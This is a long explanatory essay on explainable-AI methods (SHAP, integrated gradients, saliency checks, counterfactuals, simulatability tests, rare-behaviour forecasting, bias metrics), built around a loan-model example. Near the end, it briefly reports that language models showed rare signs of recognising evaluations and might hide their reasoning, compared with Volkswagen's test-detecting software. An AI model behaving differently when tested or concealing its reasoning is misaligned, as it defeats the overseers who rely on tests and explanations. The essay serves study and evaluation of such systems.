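Suppose another lender's model gives applicants 100 points if they have a long credit history and 0 otherwise. Half of the applicants have a long history. Applicants also give their postcode, which the model ignores, but everyone with a long history lives in one postcode and everyone else lives in another.

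An applicant with a short history scores 0, against an average of 50, leaving −50 points to divide between history and postcode. In the conditional version, knowing either the history or the postcode lowers the expected score to 0. Whichever comes first therefore gets the full −50 and the other gets 0, and averaging over the two orders gives each −25. In the interventional version, postcode never changes the expected score, so history gets −50 and postcode gets 0.

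Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use an example with the same structure in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue that the interventional version is the right one. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world, so to find an input's effect on the model, one should set that input and leave the others as they would have been. They also worried that other researchers were "improving" SHAP by computing the conditional version more exactly.

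The problem also occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a simple model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available inputs, but the conditional version gave non-zero shares to the other seven as well. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, so that no two patients had exactly the same values, the conditional version gave all ten inputs identical shares.

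The interventional version also has a weakness, because it runs the model on cases that may not exist. For the second lender, these include people with a long history who live in the short-history postcode, and there are no such people. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises this objection for physical systems such as the weather, where mixing values from different moments can create impossible states and misleading explanations. A model may behave strangely on impossible inputs, and nobody would have had a reason to test it on them.

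When the question is what the model used, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument. The conditional version measures how much each fact would help an outsider guess the score. That can be worth knowing, but it is a mistake to tell an applicant that a postcode counted against them when the model never used it. If a report of SHAP values doesn't name the version, readers can't tell which one they have.

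### Integrated gradients

Another approach, for neural networks, uses gradients, which software can calculate with little computation. The gradient for an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Plain gradients fail when the output has levelled off. Suppose an output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, though the input is responsible for the entire output.

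Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up gradients along a route. The user picks a baseline *x′*, such as an all-black image, and the method moves in a straight line from there to the real input *x*:

share of input *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* ] dα

The integral averages the gradient along the path from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough to approximate it. The shares add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

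The loan formula accepts input values between 0 and 1, even though no applicant has half a credit history. Suppose the baseline for the applicant with only a steady income is the applicant with neither factor. History stays at 0 all the way from the baseline to the applicant, so the gradient for income is 20 throughout, and income gets +20 while history gets 0. The shares correctly add up to 70 − 50, but the short history gets no share, even though it is why the lender declined the application. For the same reason, every black pixel gets zero when the baseline is a black image, which is a problem if the picture shows a black cat.

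If the baseline is instead the applicant with both factors, income gets 0 and history gets −30, the number that SHAP didn't provide. Shapley values with that baseline give the same result, so the improvement comes from the choice of baseline, not from the gradients. Miller's account of contrastive questions suggests that a declined applicant usually wants a comparison with someone the lender approved, rather than with an average over all 200 applicants.

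Even with an agreed baseline, the two methods can disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input that is 1, because it limits the output. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". They also claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. They supply four other sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients.

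### Randomised networks

People usually view attributions for an image as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the largest shares. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used two tests to check whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. The first replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the new maps with the old. The second trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map stays the same in either test, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

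Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients from one of the later layers, passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when all the model's weights were random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model, and viewers find such outlines convincing because they can recognize the object.

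With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised much of the network, but the signs of the shares (for or against "bird") lost all correlation with the originals almost immediately. Someone looking only at the picture would have missed this change.

The tests have had critics. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reformulated version in which each image contains several objects. Guided backpropagation passes this version, so a failure may partly reflect the choice of test images. Passing also proves little, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

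### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. By disagreement they mostly meant differences in the top inputs, their order or their signs. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. The loan example supports this view, since LIME gives history about +23 because having one would help, while SHAP gives it −14 because lacking one hurt.

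The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. The results depended heavily on the kind of data:

- For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
- For a network trained on the COMPAS criminal justice data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.
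- For images cut into large patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Pixel by pixel, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate survey, they asked practitioners how they settled such conflicts at work. Only 14 people had met the problem and answered this question. Of these, 12 used arbitrary rules or had no idea what to do, which is the paper's headline figure of 86%. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and only two used any measure of faithfulness. When people in the survey saw conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave for choosing one were that it matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility.

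Some of this disagreement is harmless. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, and a SHAP value measures a departure from the average, so there's no reason to expect the same ranking from both. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which of two methods is correct usually makes no sense until someone has stated the assumptions. Every method makes assumptions about what an absent input means, what the baseline is, what route to take from it, or which neighbours count as near. These assumptions explain why the methods differ, but a loan officer with two different rankings still has to decide what to write to the applicant.

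### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that raising an input with a positive share doesn't necessarily raise the output, and that an input with a share of zero can still matter.

Their main theorem covers any method that is complete and also linear. (Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input gets the share it would get alone.) SHAP and integrated gradients are both. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether an X-ray model is affected by a watermark in the corner of the image, and decides by looking at the watermark's share. Call the chance of catching a model that uses the watermark the rule's sensitivity, and the chance of clearing a model that doesn't its specificity, each measured on the worst case. Then

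specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 50% on both, so no rule based on these shares can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The proof constructs pairs of models that give an input the same share, although near the case being explained, one model's output rises as that input increases and the other's falls. This is possible because the shares depend on how the model behaves at the baseline or across the whole population, which may be far from that case. Someone can therefore give the model any behaviour near the case, then adjust its behaviour far away until the share reaches any chosen value.

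The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously and a type of model flexible enough to bend in this way, as most neural networks are. It doesn't apply to the loan model, which has two yes/no inputs. It also concerns only what can be guaranteed, and attributions might work better on real networks than on the ones in the proof. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better on the image datasets.

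People do rely on such inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival measure.

Their remedy is to test the model directly. To find out whether a watermark matters, one can vary it many times and see whether the output changes. For ten pixels, and a model whose output can't jump too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would catch over 90% of the models that use the watermark, with no false alarms.

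*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, for very simple functions in which one group of inputs is correlated. It suggests scoring groups of inputs as well as individual ones. In the loan formula, for example, 20 points belong to income, 10 to history and 20 to the pair, so any method that must assign the last 20 to one input or the other will misdescribe the model.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

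Recent work has mostly confirmed these problems, sometimes in very small models. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe a model with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is always 1. If the first input is 0, the output is 1.5 or −0.5, depending on the second. When both inputs are 1, only a change to the first can alter the output, yet the first input's SHAP value is 0 and the second's is 0.25.

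The first input scores zero because revealing it before the second raises the expected output by 0.25, revealing it afterwards lowers it by 0.25, and the two effects cancel. The other version of SHAP gives the same score because the two inputs are independent. A defender could say that SHAP has correctly divided the difference from the average among the inputs, which is all it is meant to do. Létoffé and colleagues reply that people read the scores as importance, and they propose a corrected score in which *v* depends on whether a set of inputs guarantees the prediction.

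Researchers have also begun applying SHAP to features inside language models instead of to words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores with the effects of altering those features, and found that SHAP failed to get the direction of the effects right. The test was small, covered one task (judging whether text is positive or negative), and lacked the data to rule out modest effects, so the result is a reason for caution but is not conclusive.

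### Where attribution earns its keep

None of this makes attribution useless. Its best record is in debugging, where a wrong answer costs little because an engineer can check it.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Christian from atheist posts in old online discussions. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but on only 57% of web pages about the same subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. The researchers then showed LIME's explanations to crowd workers with no training in machine learning, who marked words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds of deletions, each taking under four minutes, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

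They also built the husky-and-wolf classifier that relied on snow, deliberately training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. There was no control group, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the change, and few real models have a fault this obvious. Still, the explanations correctly identified snow as the feature the classifier relied on, and anyone could confirm this by editing the snow out of the pictures.

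Rudin objects that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. This matters less for an engineer, who needs a good hint and can discard bad ones, than for a declined applicant, who has no way to tell the good hints from the bad.

Attribution also works when the question is narrow and matches the calculation. For example, SHAP measures how much each input contributes to an applicant's score being 3 points below average. An insurer that has to itemise a premium needs shares that add up to the total. *ShapShift* (2026) uses Shapley values to explain why a model's predictions have shifted between two datasets, and presents the result as a starting point for deciding what to ask next. It also warns that a factor's share depends on which other factors are in the analysis.

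### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. The applicant who scored 70 might be told, "If you had a long credit history, you would have scored 100 and we would have approved the loan." *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) draws the basic contrast with attribution, which divides the existing prediction among the inputs, whereas a counterfactual explanation constructs a different input.

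The software usually searches for the input *x′* closest to *x* that gets the desired output, such as a score of at least 80. Létoffé and colleagues give a stricter definition, under the name contrastive explanation. This is a set of inputs, none of which can be left out, that could change the prediction if they varied while the rest stayed fixed. Its counterpart, an abductive explanation, is a smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the others are.

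| Applicant has | Decision | Changes that would reverse it | Facts that guarantee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Declined | Income and history together | No steady income; or short history |
| Steady income only | Declined | History | Short history |
| Long history only | Declined | Income | No steady income |
| Both | Approved | Income; or history | Steady income and long history |

These answers need no average, baseline or weights. Anyone who can query the model can easily check them by submitting the altered application. The applicant with neither factor learns that improving only one of them will not change the outcome, which a list of separate shares would not show.

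Counterfactuals get harder to use as the number of inputs grows. A model with 30 inputs may have hundreds of ways to reach approval, and which is "closest" depends on how the software compares an extra year of credit history with an extra £1,000 of income. The closest may be useless to the applicant if, for example, it requires being ten years older. Létoffé and colleagues point out that contrastive explanations are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. For an image classifier, the smallest change that reverses the answer may be a scatter of pixels that no person would notice, and describing it explains very little.

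A counterfactual is also true only of the model that produced it. The applicant may spend five years building a credit history and then find that the lender has changed the cut-off. Nor does a counterfactual describe how the model reached its decision, since the rival formula with 25 points for each input gives the same table.

### How much of the analysts' list this covers

Attribution is suited to explaining single outputs. To describe a model as a whole, software usually averages the absolute SHAP values over many cases. *φ-Table* (2025) notes that the resulting ranking leaves out direction, uncertainty, fidelity and stability. For the 200 loan applicants, the interventional version gives averages of 15 for income and 10 for history. A good income never makes up for a short history here, but someone might conclude from these averages that it can.

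Attribution doesn't reveal the mechanism either, partly by design. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently they work inside. So if the output being attributed is the lender's decision and not the score, the real formula and the rival one must have identical attributions.

The table compares attribution with the parts of explainable AI that analysts and public agencies name. The four rows after the one on single outputs come from Gartner.

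| Part | Does attribution supply it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts for single outputs | Yes | If the method, version and baseline are stated |
| Describes the model | Partly | Ranks the inputs, but can hide how they combine and omits the mechanism |
| States strengths and weaknesses | No | The calculation never uses the information about who repaid |
| Predicts likely behaviour | Partly | Some methods help with small changes; SHAP and integrated gradients can get the direction wrong |
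| Identifies potential biases | Partly | Can show that a model uses age, but may miss an input that stands in for age |
| Suits a particular audience | No | Somebody still has to turn the numbers into a usable explanation |
| Is correct | Not by itself | Needs a separate test against the model |
| Holds back outside the system's limits | No | Produces shares for any input, including a mistyped one |
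| Helps correct mistakes | Partly | Gives developers hints to test |

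## Predicting how a model will behave

Gartner and DARPA both expect explainable AI to help people anticipate what a model will do. Prediction is also the strictest test of an explanation, because people's predictions can be checked against the model's decisions instead of relying on their own view of how well they understand it. For example, a loan officer who claims to understand the lender's model can predict its decisions on the next ten applications and count the mistakes.

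Researchers call the ability to predict a model's output simulatability and test it with two tasks. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output after a stated change to the input. For example, a person might be told that the model declined an applicant with neither a steady income nor a long credit history, then asked to predict the model's decision if the applicant had both.

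### A correct attribution and a wrong prediction

That applicant scored 50. The interventional version of SHAP gives income a share of −14 and history a share of −9. The calculation is correct, since the average score is 73 and 73 − 14 − 9 = 50. A reader who expects each missing advantage to win back its share would make these predictions:

| The applicant gains | Score the reader expects | Real score | Decision the reader expects | Real decision |
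|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 64 | 70 | Declined | Declined |
| Long history | 59 | 60 | Declined | Declined |
| Both | 73 | 100 | Declined | Approved |

Adding back both shares can only ever lead to the average of 73, but an applicant with both advantages is well above average.

An applicant who receives the two SHAP numbers in a letter might give up because of them, although one could fairly say that the applicant misused the numbers. The sentence "We approve only applicants who have both a steady income and a long history" would have led to the right decision in all three rows.

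The table also shows how easily a tester can make a test too simple. If the tester had changed only one input at a time, the reader would have predicted every decision correctly.

Prediction has limits as a test. The rival formula, with 25 points for each input, predicts every decision but is wrong about the mechanism. A true explanation can also fail the test. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) points out that a complete list of a model's weights is perfectly faithful, but no person could predict anything from it.

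### How to run the test

Suppose volunteers read explanations of a model and then predict 80% of its outputs. This means little by itself, because they might have managed 80% without the explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore measured accuracy twice. Their forward test has four steps:

1. People study some inputs with the model's outputs, but no explanations.
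2. They predict the outputs for new inputs.
3. They study the original examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the new inputs again.

The difference between the two accuracies is the gain from the explanations, though some of it could come from practice, since people see everything twice. A second group that repeats the steps without explanations would show how much comes from practice.

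When testing whether explanations help people predict a model's output, the explanations must not reveal that output. LIME usually shows the model's predicted probability, and an explanation such as "You scored 70 and needed 80" reveals the decision. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples separate from the ones people had to predict. In their counterfactual test, people saw an explanation for the original input and predicted the output for an altered one.

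The tester also needs to balance the inputs. A volunteer who knew who would repay could ignore the loan model and still predict 72% of its decisions, because the model is right 72% of the time. If the tester picks equal numbers of the model's right and wrong decisions, this strategy scores 50%. Volunteers must also answer every question, or an explanation that covers only a few inputs will look excellent.

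A gain of 5 points is more impressive when there was little room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, adjust for this:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Going from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap to perfect prediction, while going from 90% to 95% closes half of it.

### What people managed to predict

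Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63% of the first model's outputs and 71% of the second's.

The researchers tried five kinds of explanation and found a clear gain in two of 20 comparisons. LIME added about 11 points on the census data, with a margin of error of 9. A method that showed a similar known case added about 10 points on counterfactual questions, with a similar margin. About one comparison in 20 would look clear by chance even if no method worked, so both results need repeating.

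The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. A display that combined several methods got some of the best ratings but did not clearly help students predict the model's behavior.

The students failed to predict one change in the film model's answer. The model had rated a review positive, and a method called Anchor, which looks for words that all but guarantee an output, picked out "bittersweet". When that word was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed, the model's answer switched to negative. The students could learn from the explanation that "bittersweet" was sufficient for the positive rating, but not how the model would rate the review without it.

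Inherently interpretable models can be hard to predict too. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people, using a model that priced New York apartments. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its outputs, and the model used either two or eight features of each apartment. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same price, to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation differed.

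In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's prices best. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, worse even than those who saw no formula. (Seeing a formula also made people less likely to correct one glaring overestimate, so it is possible to predict a model well and still miss its mistakes.)

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested 1,000 people on types of model that researchers usually consider interpretable. They also found that participants' accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic operations rose. A vendor who claims that a model is interpretable by design should therefore also state the model's size.

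Predicting a series of actions seems harder still. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues had 124 people watch an AI play a simple strategy game in which it chose which quarter of the map to attack. Participants predicted each of 14 choices before the AI made it. Afterwards, depending on their group, they saw a map of what the AI had attended to, bars showing the rewards it expected, both, or neither.

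The reward bars helped prediction more than the maps did, but accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next in every group, and no group improved over the session. People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote better descriptions of how the AI worked than people who saw neither, so explanations can improve people's descriptions of a system without reliably improving their predictions.

### The radiology study

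Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, present a medical success from the agency's programme, involving an algorithm that looked for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. According to the slides, radiologists "could predict the algorithm more effectively than they could the condition".

*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that DARPA helped to fund. The participants were seven trainee radiologists and one medical student. Each judged eight X-rays, and the AI misjudged half of them. For each X-ray, participants made their own diagnosis and then studied four other X-rays, chosen to teach them how the AI judged such images. They then saw a saliency map of the original X-ray and predicted the AI's verdict on it.

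Participants correctly predicted the AI's verdict on 6 of 8 X-rays on average, where guessing would give 4, and nobody got fewer than 5. Their predictions followed the AI's verdicts even after the researchers allowed for the participants' own diagnoses, so they weren't simply assuming that the AI agreed with them.

But nobody made predictions without the explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations helped. The saliency map is a bigger problem because it came close to showing participants the verdict they were asked to predict. It displayed the AI's estimated probability of pneumothorax at each pixel, and the AI reaches its verdict by checking whether enough pixels have high probabilities.

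The comparison on DARPA's slide is also uneven, because the doctors diagnosed from the X-ray alone but had the map and the four examples when they predicted the AI's verdict. In a fairer test, the doctors would make their prediction before seeing the map, and a second group would see the same four examples with only the AI's verdicts.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answer in a sentence, and the sentence often implies how it would answer other questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, it should also say that penguins can. Chen and colleagues turned this into two measures:

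- Precision takes the new questions whose answers a reader can infer from the explanation, and gives the share on which the model's answer matches the inference.
- Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions. "All birds can fly" scores higher than "eagles can fly" because it covers more varied questions.

Researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning. GPT-4, for instance, answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork. This explanation implies that pork belly would also be hard to find there, but when the researchers asked whether it was, GPT-4 answered no.

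Precision ranged from 77% to 84%. It had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to give explanations that people like may not make it more predictable. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, the researchers forced the model to justify answers it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. But they had no figure for prediction without explanations, so it is unclear how much of the roughly 80% precision was due to the explanations.

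Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement, but a two-point gain in accuracy over about 700 questions could easily be chance. The rise in confidence was much larger and almost entirely unjustified.

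The volunteers' comments suggest that people did best when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, and worse when it contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the next answer.

Mayne and colleagues give the most favourable evidence. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them from real records of patients, employees and bank customers. For example, a model might decide whether a patient had heart disease and explain why. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second patient who differed from the first in one or two ways.

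Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 points, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. An explanation written by a different model that had given the same answer helped slightly less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests models have some information about their own reasons that other models lack.

Some explanations did worse than the average. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Explanations of moral dilemmas closed only 6% of the gap, compared with 43% for diabetes. Some of the remaining gap comes from models answering the same question differently each time they are asked,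 rather than from poor explanations.

All these tests used short, fixed answers. Longer outputs are harder to score, as *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) explains. If a model says that its news summaries include the key event, a reader can predict that a summary of an article about the Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the exact words, so the tester has to decide which features of the output to score.

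### When a model stands in for the reader

Mayne and colleagues used language models as predictors, as many researchers now do, because people are slow and expensive. This is risky because models may not respond to explanations as people do. Hong and Roth's stronger model judge gained about 15 points from explanations and the weaker one about 30, far more than the volunteers did. On the questions that people also answered, the model judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

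Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that a model can score well without using the explanation. Their predictors had to guess how a classifier would label texts, such as biographies by profession. A predictor given the label names but no examples or explanations scored above 70% on several datasets. It could work out the profession from the biography and assume the classifier did the same. In one comparison, an explanation that linked dentists with "Dentistry" and "teeth" scored the same as one that displayed "Scholarship" and "Professor".

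One remedy is to replace the labels with codes, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", but Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another loophole. They wrote an empty explanation that only said which profession each code stood for, and it beat every genuine method of its type. They recommend including an empty explanation in any such test, using extra cases where the classifier is wrong, and trying several predictors.

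Better prose doesn't seem to make up for missing information. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared several ways of describing feature attributions to a model judge. Quoting the most influential sentence from the source text helped the judge more than the other attribution formats did. Having a language model rewrite the evidence more fluently added very little.

### How few papers test their claims on people

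Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested a method on people.

The true share of papers that tested people is probably higher, because the search missed any that didn't use one of the search phrases in the title or abstract. In reviews of smaller samples from leading conferences, Moshkovitz and colleagues found 11%, and Nauta and colleagues found about one in five. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their figure were ten times too low, the true share would still be only 7%.

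The figure also includes any human study, whatever its type or quality. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, and Hase and Bansal's results suggest that such ratings are a poor guide to whether a method helps people predict what a model will do. The share of papers that measured prediction must therefore be even smaller than the figure.

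### Predicting from tests alone

People can often predict a model's behavior without any explanation of it. Four test applications are enough to predict the loan model's decisions. Nobody can try every input to a chatbot, but a tester can send it thousands of typical requests and count how often it makes a certain mistake. If users later make similar requests, that count is a good forecast of how often the mistake will occur, and an explanation adds little.

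Rare behaviour is harder to forecast from tests. If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 tests, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000 (by a standard rule, the 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests). At that rate, a model handling a million requests a day would give 3,000 harmful answers a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, get more out of a small test. Instead of recording whether each request produced a harmful answer, they estimate the probability *p* that it would. Even a request that the model nearly always refuses may have a small *p*, and small probabilities add up:

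chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. An ordinary test of 1,000 such requests would reveal the problem only about 1% of the time.

To forecast the riskiest request in a much larger set, the researchers take the ten highest probabilities from the test and convert each to a score, −log(−log *p*). These scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests, and the researchers extend that line to the larger number. They used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and for requests about dangerous chemicals and germs, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%, but the forecast is still much more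 useful than a test that found nothing.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success. It reliably forecast the risk from 70% of a set of 7,725 requests using estimates from the other 30%. The set consisted of 309 requests in 25 wordings each, so the result is good evidence about more requests of the same kind but little evidence about new kinds.

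Jones and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Their method assumes that the test requests resemble those the model receives after deployment, but attackers adapt and customers find new uses for a product.

Explanations are most useful when conditions change. If the lender moves its cut-off, you can work out the new decisions from the real formula, but not from the four old decisions alone. The rival formula won't do either, because it gives wrong answers at a cut-off of 75. Like the tests, an explanation that only summarises past behaviour can't show what the model will do after such a change.

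Testing also fails if a system behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Suppose the lender secretly adds 20 points to any application sent from the regulator's office. The regulator would conclude that one advantage is enough for a loan. Reading the code would reveal the added points, but running LIME or SHAP from the same office would not, because both work by querying the model.

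A language model might do something similar without being programmed to. Mayne and colleagues saw rare signs that models had recognised an evaluation, and they warn that such recognition could distort future results. They also do not know whether a model's explanations would remain informative if it had a reason to hide its reasoning.

Nobody can find this out for a large model by reading its code. The regulator could still catch the lender by comparing its own test results with the lender's decisions on real applicants, and a company can check a chatbot the same way by sampling conversations from ordinary use.

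## Finding bias

Gartner's definition of explainable AI also includes identifying potential biases. Such a bias is a difference in how a model treats groups of people, so finding one requires comparing many decisions. An explanation usually covers either one decision or the rules behind all of them, and neither kind includes this comparison. The lender could send every declined applicant a letter that faithfully explains the decision and still not know that one group gets far fewer loans than another.

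Anyone who wants to know whether the loan model is biased has five things to do:

1. Name the groups to compare and the harm to look for.
2. Choose a measure that fits the harm.
3. Compare the groups' outcomes and the model's errors.
4. Look for inputs that stand in for group membership.
5. Trace the cause of any gap.

An explanation of the model helps mainly with the last two.

### Comparing outcomes and errors

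Suppose the lender's 200 applicants fall into two groups of 100, X and Y. In each group, 60 people would repay a loan. The model approves 50 people from X, of whom 45 repay, and 30 from Y, of whom 27 repay. Three common measures apply:

- **Selection-rate ratio** = (approved in Y ÷ applicants in Y) ÷ (approved in X ÷ applicants in X). A ratio of 1 means that both groups get loans at the same rate, which researchers call demographic parity.
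- **Equal opportunity** holds if (approved people who would repay ÷ all people who would repay) is the same in both groups.
- **Predictive parity** holds if (approved people who repay ÷ all approved people) is the same in both groups.

| | X | Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | Ratio of 0.6 |
| Good borrowers approved | 45 of 60 (75%) | 27 of 60 (45%) | Gap of 30 points |
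| Approved applicants who repay | 45 of 50 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | Equal |

The groups are equal by predictive parity and far apart by the other two measures. The ratio of 0.6 is also well below four-fifths, the screen that US employers use to spot hiring practices that may disadvantage a group. (The screen's official standing is now in doubt. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the federal guidelines behind it rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. According to National Law Review, the employment regulator's agenda projected final action on rescinding them in November. Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, reports experts' advice that employers should keep measuring such gaps anyway.)

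A lender could easily miss the problem, because it has repayment records only for the people it approved, and those people repay equally often in both groups. To measure equal opportunity, it would have to lend to some people the model would decline, or find substitute data.

The three measures are linked by simple arithmetic:

share of good borrowers approved = approval rate × repayment rate among the approved ÷ share of the group who would repay

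For X this is 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 75%, and for Y it is 0.3 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 45%. If two groups contain equal shares of good borrowers, as these do, a model can satisfy all three measures at once. If the shares differ, it can't unless it approves no good borrowers. Suppose only 40 people in Y would repay. A model that met equal opportunity and predictive parity would then approve people in Y at two-thirds the rate of X, so it would fail the four-fifths screen.

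Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* that more than fifty measures of fairness exist and that many are incompatible. They call the choice between them a value judgement, so whoever makes it should state and defend it. If the harm is that creditworthy people can't get loans, equal opportunity is the best fit of the three. Predictive parity is also defensible, since it makes an approval equally reliable evidence about a borrower from either group. But a lender that picked it after seeing the table would deserve suspicion, so it is safest to choose the measure before calculating it.

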